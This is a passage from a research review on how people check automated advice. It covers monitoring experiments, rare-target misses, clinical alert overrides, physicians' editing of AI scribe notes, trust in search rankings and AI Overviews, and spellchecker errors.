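### Looking without noticing

The gap between 97.4% and 92.0% of readings looks too small to account for a more than fourfold difference in errors. The difference may be partly because students opened some readings without taking them in. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, 6 had left necessary readings unopened, but the other 5 had opened everything they needed to reject it.

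The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided and asked what the readings had shown. Four of the five could not answer correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow had been much lower. The fourth could not recall how two of the readings compared. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could give no clear reason for following it. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, 73 could recall every necessary reading they had checked.

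Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". They compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. But the students answered only after they had made their decision, so some may have seen the true reading and then misremembered it to fit that decision.

Timings from the first Berlin experiment make that less likely to be the full explanation. Before the aid made an error, the students who later noticed it spent the same time on each reading as those who missed it. When the error came, those who noticed it slowed down, while the others kept to their usual pace. A supervisor could not have predicted which students would miss the error from how much they opened or how fast they read.

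Across the two experiments, 29 students with the aid followed a wrong diagnosis, and 16 of them had opened every necessary reading. A manager relying on the click records would have concluded that those 16 had checked thoroughly. Software that records whether a reviewer opened a file or scrolled to the end has the same weakness. Such records can show that someone did not check, but testing whether people notice errors when they do check requires deliberately seeded errors.

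### Rare errors

The automation erred often in most of these experiments. Even the more reliable automation in the 1993 experiment missed two malfunctions every ten minutes. Many tools are wrong far less often, and people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Volunteers looked for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They had no automated aid to trust and had to respond to every picture, so neither misplaced trust nor a lower checking rate can explain the result.

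Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that when targets are rare, people mainly become more willing to answer that nothing is there. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suspected that many misses of rare targets were hasty key presses. In a 2007 experiment, they let people correct their previous answer, and rarity then had little effect on misses. But when Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe allowed corrections in harder searches that resembled luggage screening in 2009, people still missed many of the rare targets. Haste therefore explains some of the misses, probably more in easy searches than in hard ones.

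The effect also appears among professionals. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped a set of mammograms into the ordinary work of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the set. When radiologists read the same set in a session where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%.

If people checked AI output the way they search pictures, even reviewers who looked at everything would catch a smaller share of errors as tools improved. Suppose a tool's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and reviewers miss errors at the rates that Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005. They would catch 84% of the errors at first and 70% later. If catching an error saves an hour, the average check would save 5 minutes at first and about 25 seconds later, a twelvefold drop for a tenfold improvement in the tool. Reviewers would still miss fewer errors in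 total, about 3 in every thousand outputs instead of 16. Reading code or prose is very different from searching a picture, so the actual figures could be quite different. But a test in which one output in ten is wrong probably overstates the detection rate people would achieve with a tool that is wrong once in a hundred.

### From hours to months

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people check automation less over time. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) reports that 131 people came to depend less on automation during two hours of surveillance with several simulated drones and some automated help. Their accuracy on the harder task also fell over time, especially when the automation was unreliable.

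| Experiment | Length | What the researchers measured | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Two hours | Share of automation failures detected | Stayed low with constant reliability, rose above 80% with varying reliability |
| Bailey and Scerbo | Three sessions | Monitoring for failures | Got worse |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | Two hours | Share of necessary readings opened | No significant change |
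| Onnasch and colleagues | 30 minutes | Share of looks that went to the gauges | Rose from 30% to 34% |
| Wohleber et al. | Two hours | Dependence on automation | Fell |

Only Bailey and Scerbo's study shows a clear decline in monitoring. In the 1993 experiment, the group using automation with constant reliability seems to have had a low detection rate from early on. The gap between the groups widened largely because the group using automation with varying reliability improved. The experiment is nevertheless often cited as evidence that people grow complacent.

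Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. In the first Berlin experiment, checking declined if one counts clicks on every useful reading, but not if one counts only the necessary ones. The tasks also differed. Every fault in the Berlin simulation set off an alarm and required a decision, and checking held up. Bailey and Scerbo's participants had to keep returning to the displays of a system that almost never failed, and they got worse at it. Answering a coding agent's approval prompts is more like the Berlin task, while letting the agent run and glancing at it occasionally is more like Bailey and Scerbo's. The difference in tasks can't fully explain the disagreement, because the students whom Onnasch and colleagues tracked also had to check the gauges unprompted to find what the alarm missed, and they checked more often over time. However, they worked for only half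 an hour, with less reliable automation, and were still getting better at the simulation.

Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that these effects usually develop over months and years in real work, while laboratory experiments have to imitate them within a few hours. This short timescale can exaggerate a decline because participants get tired, or hide one because they have often just heard that the automation is imperfect and are still improving at the task.

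Tools with realistic error rates are also difficult to study in a few hours. If a tool is wrong 1% of the time, there is an 82% chance that 20 outputs will contain no errors. To estimate a detection rate of around 50% to within 10 percentage points, a researcher needs about 100 errors, or about 10,000 outputs from such a tool. Researchers therefore use automation that fails far more often than most people would tolerate, or they test each person on a single failure and learn little about any individual.

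The findings about how people miss errors should apply to months of use better than the trends measured during the experiments. Students opened readings without taking them in after less than a day with the aid, and radiologists missed rare cancers after years of practice. The finding that 20 correct diagnoses did no more harm than 5 is much weaker evidence about long-term use, because a programmer with a coding agent may see 20 correct outputs on her first morning.

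## Clinical alerts and AI-drafted notes over months and years

Hospitals have records of people using the same software for far longer than any laboratory session. When a doctor prescribes a drug on a computer, the system logs each warning it displays and what the doctor does next, and some hospitals have kept these logs for a decade or more. The logs measure how often clinicians act on warnings, not how often they check them. Some clinics have recently begun recording how doctors edit AI-drafted notes, which comes closer to measuring checking.

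### How a prescribing alert works

A prescribing alert appears when a new order conflicts with something in the patient's record. *Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues) describes a system at two Boston hospitals that compared every prescription with the patient's recorded allergies. It raised an alert for an allergy to the drug itself (a definite match), to another drug in the same group (a probable match), or to a drug in a group that can cause similar reactions (a possible match). For example, a recorded penicillin allergy would trigger an alert for cephalexin, a related antibiotic. The doctor could then cancel the prescription, or override the alert and type a reason.

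The doctor has already chosen the drug when the alert appears, so overriding the alert means trusting her own judgement over the software's. She would be accepting advice unchecked if she cancelled the prescription without checking whether the alert was right.

Checking an alert means comparing it with other information, such as whether the patient has taken the drug safely since the allergy was recorded. A doctor who does this and then overrides the alert creates the same log entry as one who dismisses it immediately. Override rates therefore don't measure how often or how thoroughly doctors check alerts.

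*Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) defines alert fatigue as a physician's declining response to one type of alert after repeated exposure to it. By this definition, a high override rate alone does not show fatigue, because the rate may have been just as high when the alert was introduced.

### Response to the same alert over time

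Two American studies looked for such a decline and came to different conclusions. Embi and Leonard's *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012) followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks. An alert invited the physician to refer any patient who seemed suitable for a clinical trial that was recruiting. According to *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*, in the trade publication Health Data Management, physicians responded to about 50% of the alerts at first and 35% in the final week. The response rate dropped by 2.7% every two weeks before levelling off, and it dropped further among community physicians than university physicians.

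Referrals dropped much more steeply, from about 33% of alerts to 9%. About two-thirds of responses led to a referral at the start, compared with about a quarter by the end. This could be because physicians tired of the alert, or because they ran short of suitable patients. Once a physician has referred everyone who is willing, more of the later alerts will be for people who have already said no or who turn out not to qualify. A physician who noticed this would have good reason to respond less often.

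Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, a study of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to 2013. One was overload, in which clinicians receive too much information to pick out what matters. The other was desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect with repetition.

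To test for desensitisation, the researchers tracked six newly introduced reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, each for at least six months. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65. They thought this fall was probably seasonal, since patients who came in late in the winter had often had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly for six months and then slowly fell, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

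Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients they saw made no difference.

A 30% drop in the acceptance rate can mean only a small drop in the number of reminders a clinician acts on. A clinician who accepts 21% of three reminders per visit acts on an average of 0.63. If a fourth reminder cuts her acceptance rate to 14.7%, she acts on 0.59, which is nearly as many. This may be because she has time for only so many reminders or because the extra ones are less useful. However, the study compared different clinicians, so it can't show how one clinician would respond to an added reminder. Clinicians who received more reminders may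 have differed in other ways, although the study adjusted for how many medical conditions their patients had.

Several things could explain why only Embi and Leonard found a decline:

- **The request.** A trial alert asks a busy doctor for help with someone else's research, and the supply of suitable patients can run out. A vaccination reminder concerns the patient's own care, and new patients keep becoming due.
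- **Earlier exposure.** Ancker and colleagues' clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year. They may already have been paying little attention to reminders when the six new ones arrived, leaving less room for a decline.
- **Sample size.** Ancker and colleagues had suitable data from only 46 clinicians for the new reminders. If acceptance had fallen by the same proportion as in the trial study, a rate of 20% would have dropped to 14%, which could be hard to see in monthly data from so few people.

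The two results are therefore compatible. Physicians sometimes become less responsive to an alert over several months, but the trial study can't show how much of the decline is due to fatigue and how much to a shrinking supply of suitable patients. There is stronger evidence that clinicians respond less when they receive many repetitive reminders, but it doesn't show much about how one person changes with experience.

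### Overrides over a decade

In studies covering longer periods, override rates mostly rose. Topaz and colleagues analysed 611,192 drug allergy alerts from the two Boston hospitals and found that the override rate rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, so the share of alerts that led doctors to cancel a prescription fell by about a quarter, from 16.7% to 12.4%. Earlier studies at one of the hospitals found override rates of about 50% in 1995 and 80% in 2002. Légat and colleagues cite another study in which the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 68.6% in 2001 to 81.2% in 2006, although the first figure comes from only 105 alerts.

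None of this shows that individual doctors became less careful. Topaz and colleagues compared alerts from different years without following the same people, and the staff of a teaching hospital changes constantly as trainees come and go. The number of alerts also grew. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015), a related analysis of the same hospitals, reports that opioid alerts rose from 10,500 in 2004 to 55,048 in 2013, while the override rate rose from 85.1% to 89.7%. On those figures, doctors cancelled about 1,600 opioid orders in the first year and about 5,700 in the last, more than three times as many, even though they heeded a smaller share of the alerts.

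Repeated alerts may account for part of the increase. Doctors overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts the first time they appeared and 89.7% of repeats. If these two rates had stayed constant, the whole rise between 2004 and 2013 would have required repeats to grow from about 48% of all alerts to 83%. That would be a very large shift, so repetition is unlikely to fully explain the rise. But a growing share of repeats can raise the overall override rate even if no doctor treats either type of alert differently.

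*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) followed 993 doctors at a hospital in Seoul for 18 months after the hospital introduced a new records system in 2016. The study avoided the problem of staff turnover by including only doctors who prescribed in every month. The system's alerts appeared as a line of text below the prescription and did not interrupt the doctor. An alert counted as overridden if the doctor left the order unchanged.

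Doctors overrode 61.9% of alerts, which is low for such a system. The override rate began to rise about a year in, and the average doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The rise was larger among trainees and junior specialists than among senior staff, and among doctors who received more alerts. This is the best evidence here that the same clinicians come to override more alerts with long use, and a six-month study would have been too short to show it. But the number of alerts also rose after the first year. If many of the additional alerts were irrelevant, doctors could have overridden a larger share while being just as careful.

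A later study at the same hospital casts doubt on the logged override rate. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, read the medical records behind 382 emergency department alerts. According to the computer log, doctors had apparently followed 182 of them. But many doctors had deleted the order and prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours. Counting these cases as overrides brought the number of overrides to 355, so at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were really overrides. If doctors had learned over time that they didn't need to delete and re-enter an order, the logged override rate would have risen without any change in what patients received.

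### Whether the alerts deserved attention

Several research teams have asked experts to judge from patients' records whether overrides were justified. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The range was 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interaction warnings.

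Allergy alerts seem particularly poor. AHRQ PSNet, a US patient safety website, summarises a study of more than 150,000 of them in which reviewers judged over 96% of overrides appropriate. In many cases the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. This was also the most common reason doctors gave for overriding alerts in the Boston study, at 50.9% of the total. Hospital doctors there told the researchers they didn't feel they knew patients well enough to delete an old allergy from the record, so the same false alarm would keep returning.

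*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined interaction warnings in a primary care system whose managers had already screened out many unimportant ones. Clinicians accepted 40% of the remaining warnings, a far higher rate than in Boston. But reviewers judged only 68.2% of 496 overrides appropriate, and some of the others put patients at risk of heart damage or a dangerous drop in blood pressure. These overrides came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, so the percentage judged appropriate may be higher among clinicians in general.

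Clinicians also override fewer alerts when hospitals improve them. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant warnings. Topaz and colleagues describe a comparison of two hospitals in which staff overrode 71% of moderately serious interaction warnings at the hospital that sorted them by severity and 90% at the one that did not. These differences suggest that clinicians were not clicking through from habit alone.

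Clinicians can be right about most alerts and still miss many of the important ones, as happened in the Seoul emergency department. Park and colleagues' reviewers judged 28 of the 382 alerts relevant to the patient.

| | Relevant alerts | Irrelevant alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor followed the alert | 13 | 8 |
| Doctor overrode the alert | 15 | 340 |
| Reviewers could not judge the response | 0 | 6 |
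| Total | 28 | 354 |

The reviewers considered 353 of the doctors' 382 responses (92.4%) appropriate. A doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would have scored about 93%, because that share of the alerts was irrelevant. The doctors did tell relevant alerts from irrelevant ones to some extent, since they overrode 96% of the irrelevant alerts and 54% of the relevant ones. They still overrode more than half of the alerts they should have followed, though the 54% is a rough estimate because only 28 alerts were relevant. The reviewers also often disagreed about which responses were appropriate, and the sample came from the 20 drugs whose alerts doctors most often overrode.

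On this evidence, poor alerts explain most overrides, and clinicians are largely right to dismiss them. But people who see many false alarms don't learn to pick out the few real ones reliably.

### Faster dismissals

The time a doctor spends on an alert is a better sign of how carefully she checks it than whether she overrides it. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, studied a new alert at a hospital campus in Singapore that reminded doctors to consider whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. It came back every time a doctor opened the patient's record until someone gave a reason to keep the catheter or ordered its removal. Over about 20 months, 1,152 physicians received 66,049 alerts and dismissed 91.2% of them.

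Physicians spent an average of 5.90 seconds on their first alert and 2.43 seconds on their 60th. They dismissed 13% of alerts in under a second, which is too little time to read the text. Junior and senior physicians showed similar patterns.

Some of this speeding up is harmless. The alert always gave the same advice, so a doctor seeing it for the 60th time could recognise it without rereading it. But she still had to consider the particular patient, and the log can't show whether she did. The doctors who saw 60 or more alerts may also have differed from those who saw only a few.

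Wang and colleagues argue that habit explains many of the dismissals. They estimated each physician's habit strength, H, with a formula that updates after every alert:

new H = old H + α × (a − old H)

Here a is 1 if the physician dismissed the alert and 0 if she didn't, and α sets how fast the habit forms. Habit strength starts at zero for every physician. With α at 0.1, a physician who dismisses every alert reaches 0.65 after 10 alerts and 0.88 after 20. Physicians with higher habit strength were more likely to dismiss the next alert, and to do so within a second, even after the researchers allowed for lasting differences between physicians.

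But the score is a running average of past dismissals, weighted toward recent ones. It would also be high for a physician who had a good reason to keep dismissing the alert, such as a patient who still needed the catheter or a colleague who was responsible for the decision. Past dismissals would then predict future ones even without a habit. The sub-second dismissals are better evidence of automatic behaviour, although a doctor who had opened the same record minutes earlier could already have made up her mind.

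### Editing AI-drafted notes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor edits and signs. If she signs it without reading it, the AI's draft goes into the patient's record as it is. Reviewing the draft is therefore a full check, in which the doctor compares the note with an independent source, her own memory of the visit.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The software's vendor supplied editing data for 960 of them. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed.

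Whether this is enough editing depends on how many mistakes the drafts contain. The physicians rated 356 drafts and found that 18% left out something they would have included and 11.5% contained invented information. Errors in 5.3% of the drafts could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. If unedited notes were as likely as others to contain such an error, about 0.8% of all notes, or around 60 in the pilot, would have entered the record with the error uncorrected. The true number could be lower, since physicians presumably left the best drafts alone, or higher, since they could report only the errors they noticed.

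Other measurements of AI scribes' reliability vary widely. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial products and found failures in 28% to 97% of the notes they sampled, depending on the standard applied. A doctor deciding how carefully to read her drafts is unlikely to find a dependable error rate.

Editing is also an imperfect measure of checking. A doctor can read a good draft closely and change nothing, or rewrite a paragraph for style and overlook a wrong dose. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classified 713 edits by clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Most concerned clinical facts. Tests, procedures or orders were involved in 40.0% of edits, symptoms in 30.3% and medication in 27.3%. Some edits fell into several categories. Only 7.2% concerned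 tone or how certain the note sounded. This suggests that many edits result from checking.

However, when the same group interviewed 30 clinicians for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), many said they also edited to satisfy billing rules, protect themselves legally or shorten a wordy draft. A doctor who adds details an insurer requires changes the note's content but isn't necessarily correcting an error.

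More editing doesn't always improve the result. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians supervised an AI system that had interviewed simulated patients and drafted notes and messages. They often edited the notes, frequently to shorten them. Independent evaluators compared the edited and unedited notes and found no significant improvement in the proposed diagnoses or treatment plans. The physicians may have had few errors to correct, or they may have spent their effort on wording.

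Doctors seem to edit AI-drafted replies to patients in a similar way. In *Editing with AI* (2025), most doctors who started from an AI's answer made only minimal edits, usually to cut unnecessary detail. The researchers worried that doctors would gradually adopt the AI's wording and judgement as their own, but did not follow the doctors for long enough to find out.

In one study cited in *For the record*, a review of the use of speech technology in clinical notes, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were the most common error in the Davis pilot, and *For the record* warns that they are especially hard to catch because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. A doctor who reviews a draft an hour after the visit, having seen several other patients in between, may be relying mainly on the draft to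 remember what the patient said.

### What a fall in editing would mean

If a clinic's doctors correct half as many errors in AI drafts after a year as in the first month, the tool may have improved or the doctors may be reading less, as with the programmer's coding agent. The invented figures here, for 100 notes, show what each explanation would mean for patients' records.

| | Errors in the drafts | Share that doctors correct | Corrections | Errors left in signed notes |
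|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 40 | 80% | 32 | 8 |
| After a year, with better drafts | 20 | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| After a year, with less reading | 40 | 40% | 16 | 24 |

The editing log would show 16 corrections in both cases, although one set of signed notes would contain six times as many errors as the other. The drafts could also improve while doctors read them less, and the signed notes could then be better, worse or about the same as before.

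Editing can fall for other reasons too. Doctors may get used to the AI's style and stop rewriting it, which would reduce the number of changed words without affecting accuracy. They may also adapt to the software, for example by saying a diagnosis or examination finding aloud so that it appears in the draft. Some clinicians at Irvine said the draft could keep an earlier version of a patient's story unless someone restated the correction during the visit. A doctor who had learned to restate corrections would have less to fix afterwards, even if neither the software nor her attention had changed.

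The time doctors spend on a note is slightly more informative. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) studied the introduction of an AI scribe in 14 emergency departments between May 2024 and June 2025. They found no significant difference in active editing time between AI-assisted and conventional notes by the same clinician, which suggests clinicians were not simply signing the AI's drafts. But the measure excluded any period of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity, so it could miss careful reading. It also included time spent on style and billing.

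These studies give little indication of how editing changes with experience. The Davis pilot lasted only two months. The Irvine notes came from more than ten months of use, but the researchers pooled them to describe types of edits. The emergency department study lasted more than a year, but it compared editing time for AI-assisted and conventional notes, not for a clinician's early and later AI-assisted notes. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that a small group of clinicians made minimal edits while another group edited heavily. It suggested that familiarity with the system, time pressure and personal preference might have contributed, but comparing clinicians with one another can't separate these influences.

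Taylor and colleagues recommend that hospitals monitor the share of notes that doctors leave unedited, as an early sign that the doctors are becoming less vigilant. To interpret that figure, a hospital would also need to track the quality of the drafts. It could keep the original drafts from each month and have independent reviewers compare a sample with recordings of the visits, using the same standard throughout. Comparing the signed notes with the same recordings would show how many of the drafts' errors each doctor caught.

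## Search engines and spellcheckers

People in experiments on search engines and spellcheckers have usually used these tools for years, so they already have established habits, unlike the students who first used a simulated control panel the day before. But researchers have rarely measured the same people when they were new to the tool, so most of the evidence shows how experienced users behave but not how their habits developed.

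### Reordered search results

A search engine's ranking is advice about which page to open. A user can check it, at least roughly, by reading each result's title and short extract and deciding for herself which fits best.

*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) tracked the eyes of American college students during ten search tasks. One group saw results in Google's own order. The researchers secretly swapped the first two results for another group and reversed the whole page for a third, so that Google's top result came tenth. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the extracts there were less relevant. Those with worse rankings examined the results more closely but still succeeded less often.

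Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment with 25 students at a German university in April 2016 (*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, 2018).

| Order of results | Average time viewing the page | Position of Google's top result | Share of first clicks it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 16.5 seconds | 1st | About 80% |
| First two swapped | 23.4 seconds | 2nd | About 55% |
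| Reversed | 37.6 seconds | 10th | About 50% |

Position was still a better predictor than relevance of how often the students looked at a result, but relevance was a much better predictor of their clicks. About half of the first clicks in the reversed group went to the bottom result, whereas nobody in the normal group chose any of the last five results.

The students in the reversed group may have viewed the results for longer because they had become suspicious of the ranking, or simply because they read down the page until they found a good result, which takes longer when the good result is at the bottom.

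Two small samples from different countries can't establish the claim in the title of Schultheiß and colleagues' paper that trust in Google fell over ten years. Splitting 25 students into three groups leaves about eight in each, so one unusual student can noticeably shift a group's average. Most of the German students were studying library science or a related subject, and the researchers acknowledge that courses on web searching may have influenced them. The search tasks also differed, and Google had changed.

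The two teams also measured relevance differently. Pan and colleagues asked five outsiders to judge it, while the German students rated the results themselves after each task. A student's own ratings probably match her clicks better than a stranger's, partly because choosing a page may lead her to rate it highly. Relevance could therefore have appeared to matter more in 2016 even if both groups of students had behaved the same way.

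Relevance also had some influence in the early data. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2017) compared clicks with people's judgements of relevance and concluded that clicks were "informative but biased". It is a reprint of a 2005 paper by several of the researchers who ran the American experiment. If there was a real change by 2016, it was towards more checking, whereas growing complacency would predict less.

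### Searching instead of remembering

Benjamin Storm, Sean Stone and Aaron Benjamin (2016) studied whether using a search engine makes people more likely to use it again. In three experiments, some participants answered difficult trivia questions from memory and others used Google. Everyone then answered easier questions, such as what a baby goat is called, and could use Google. Neuroscience News' *Cognitive Offloading* reports that those who had used Google for the difficult questions were more likely to use it again, and turned to it sooner. Thirty percent of this group didn't try to answer even one of the easy questions from memory.

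UC Santa Cruz's *the more you Google, the more likely you are to keep Googling* reports that earlier use of Google made participants more likely to search, even those who had to get up from a sofa and use an old, slow iPod.

Bittner and Storm (2021) reported a replication in *Online Search Begets Online Search*. *Online searching can lead to internet fixation without reducing metacognitive confidence* (2026), which seems to be the full account of the same research, describes four experiments. The effect appeared even when the later questions were on a different topic. The researchers found no evidence that searching had made people less confident in their own knowledge, and suggested that people were becoming more habitually reliant on the internet. However, a single session is very little time to form a habit, which typically took Lally and colleagues' volunteers about two months.

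These experiments measured reliance rather than checking, because they recorded whether people used Google, not whether they compared its answer with anything else. A participant who remembers that a baby goat is a kid and searches to make sure is checking her memory, and someone who looks up a chatbot's claim is checking the chatbot. But a person who searches before trying to remember has no answer of her own to compare with the result, so reliance can increase while checking decreases. Relying on Google was also reasonable, since participants answered more accurately when they searched.

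### AI summaries and their sources

Since 2024, Google has placed AI-written summaries, which it calls AI Overviews, above the results of many searches. Each summary cites web pages that a user can open to check it.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. People opened a source cited in an AI Overview on only about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

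The 1% figure doesn't measure how often people checked the summaries, because it leaves out those who compared the summary with the extracts below it, opened an ordinary result or searched again. The researchers counted clicks on only the first three cited sources, and they collected the result pages in April, so some people may have seen a different page in March. The comparison between pages with and without summaries is also observational. Google tends to produce summaries for longer queries and for questions, and people may treat those searches differently. The differences remained when the researchers adjusted for the length and form of the query, but other differences between searches could still explain them.

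Whether people should open more sources depends partly on how reliable the summaries are. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, broke summaries down into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. An unsupported claim may still be true, so the 11.0% figure isn't an error rate. But suppose that 11% of claims were wrong, and that opening a source took a minute and revealed 80% of the errors. By the rule for when a check is worthwhile, people should open the source only if an uncaught error would do more harm than losing about 11 minutes. Many searches are for trivial facts, and someone who wants to know an actor's age loses almost nothing if the answer is wrong.

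Skipping the sources is harder to defend for medical questions. Chapekis and colleagues cite an audit by Hu and colleagues in which 84% of searches about baby care and pregnancy produced an AI Overview. The summaries gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings. The browsing results don't separate medical searches from others, so they can't show whether people checked more when a mistake could do more harm.

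Click records also miss what people read without clicking. *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026), presented at the information retrieval conference SIGIR, tracked the eye movements of 36 people as they completed ten search tasks on imitation Google pages. They looked at the AI summary for an average of 27.3 seconds and at the ordinary results for 14.8 seconds, although the ordinary results contained 2.8 times as many words. Eight participants mentioned the need to check AI summaries, and some of them said they had used the ordinary results to confirm the summaries.

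The researchers removed the AI summaries' source links because they were incompatible with the eye-tracking set-up, so the experiment can't show how often people open them. Removing the links may also have affected participants' trust. Of the 33 who answered a question about trust, 15 found the ordinary results more trustworthy, 12 preferred the AI summary and 6 gave mixed or neutral answers. Four complained that the AI did not cite its sources.

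Allawati and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues. The first ordinary result received 31% of viewing time on pages with only ordinary results, 20% when it appeared below a short direct answer, and 9% when it appeared below an AI summary. These figures suggest that people look less at the sources beneath an answer when the answer contains more. But the 9% comes from different people, tasks and pages than the other two figures, so this comparison has some of the same weaknesses as the one between American and German students.

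AI summaries don't always reduce clicks on search results. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) reports that 30 participants using an academic search engine clicked on about as many results with AI summaries as without them. A sample that small could miss a moderate difference. People looking for research papers also usually need the papers themselves, not just summaries.

People open few sources even when asked to judge an answer's accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, gave this task to 12 undergraduates, who read answers from nine AI systems. The students clicked on references most often with ChatGPT, at a rate of about 12%. They didn't check more when the references were worse. Qwen's references scored lowest for accuracy, yet students still often accepted its answers without looking at the references. However,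 the students had little chance to learn how reliable each system's references were, because they could only find out by opening them and they rarely did.

### Spellcheckers and the errors they miss

A spellchecker can flag correct text or miss a real error. Dennis Galletta and colleagues tested how people respond to both kinds of mistake in an experiment published in 2005. They asked 65 students at an American university to correct a business letter in Microsoft Word, 37 with the spelling and grammar checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that the checker flagged, five correct passages that it also flagged, and five errors that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out". The researchers divided the students into higher and lower scorers on the verbal sections of their university admissions tests.

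When Word flagged real errors, the software helped people with both lower and higher verbal scores, and the lower scorers caught up with the higher scorers. When it flagged correct text, both groups did worse than they did without the software, because they followed its suggestions and introduced errors. A high verbal score did not significantly protect people against these commission errors.

The higher scorers' performance fell most on the errors that Word missed. They found many more of these than the lower scorers did when the software was off, but they left about twice as many uncorrected when it was on and did no better than the lower scorers. Such failures to correct are omission errors. The students seem to have treated the absence of an underline as evidence that the text was correct.

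An earlier news report on a University of Pittsburgh website gives figures for the first 33 students, all undergraduates. Without the software, higher scorers made an average of 5 errors and lower scorers 12.3. With it, the averages rose to 16 and 17. Both exceed the 15 test items described in the later paper, so the early count probably used a different method or a different version of the letter. The figures still show the same narrowing of the gap between the groups.

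The higher scorers could still find errors themselves, because they did so when the software was off. Years of writing with spellcheckers may have weakened that skill somewhat, but that can't explain the difference between the two conditions. They probably read less closely when they thought the software was checking for errors, although the researchers counted only uncorrected errors and did not record how the students read.

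The letter contained as many errors that Word missed as errors it caught, so the experiment doesn't show that spellcheckers make ordinary writing worse. Suppose a writer makes 20 errors and finds 80% of them unaided, leaving 4. With a spellchecker, she corrects everything it flags but finds only 60% of the rest. If it flags 15 of the 20, she leaves 2 errors. If it flags only 6, she leaves 5.6. In this example, ignoring false flags, the software helps only if it catches more than half of her errors.

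The software of the time may have been less reliable for grammar than for spelling. Galletta and colleagues cite a test by Kies in which Word detected 6 of the 20 most common kinds of grammatical error. Writers would therefore have been wise to rely on it more for spelling, but an unmarked page looks the same whether the software has checked the spelling or the grammar.

### Gene names turned into dates

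Spreadsheets can introduce errors without marking them. If a biologist enters the gene name MARCH1 or SEPT1 in Microsoft Excel, the program may convert it to a date. According to The Conversation's *Excel autocorrect errors still plague genetic research, raising concerns over scientific rigour*, geneticists recognised in 2004 that about 30 human gene and protein names were likely to be converted this way.

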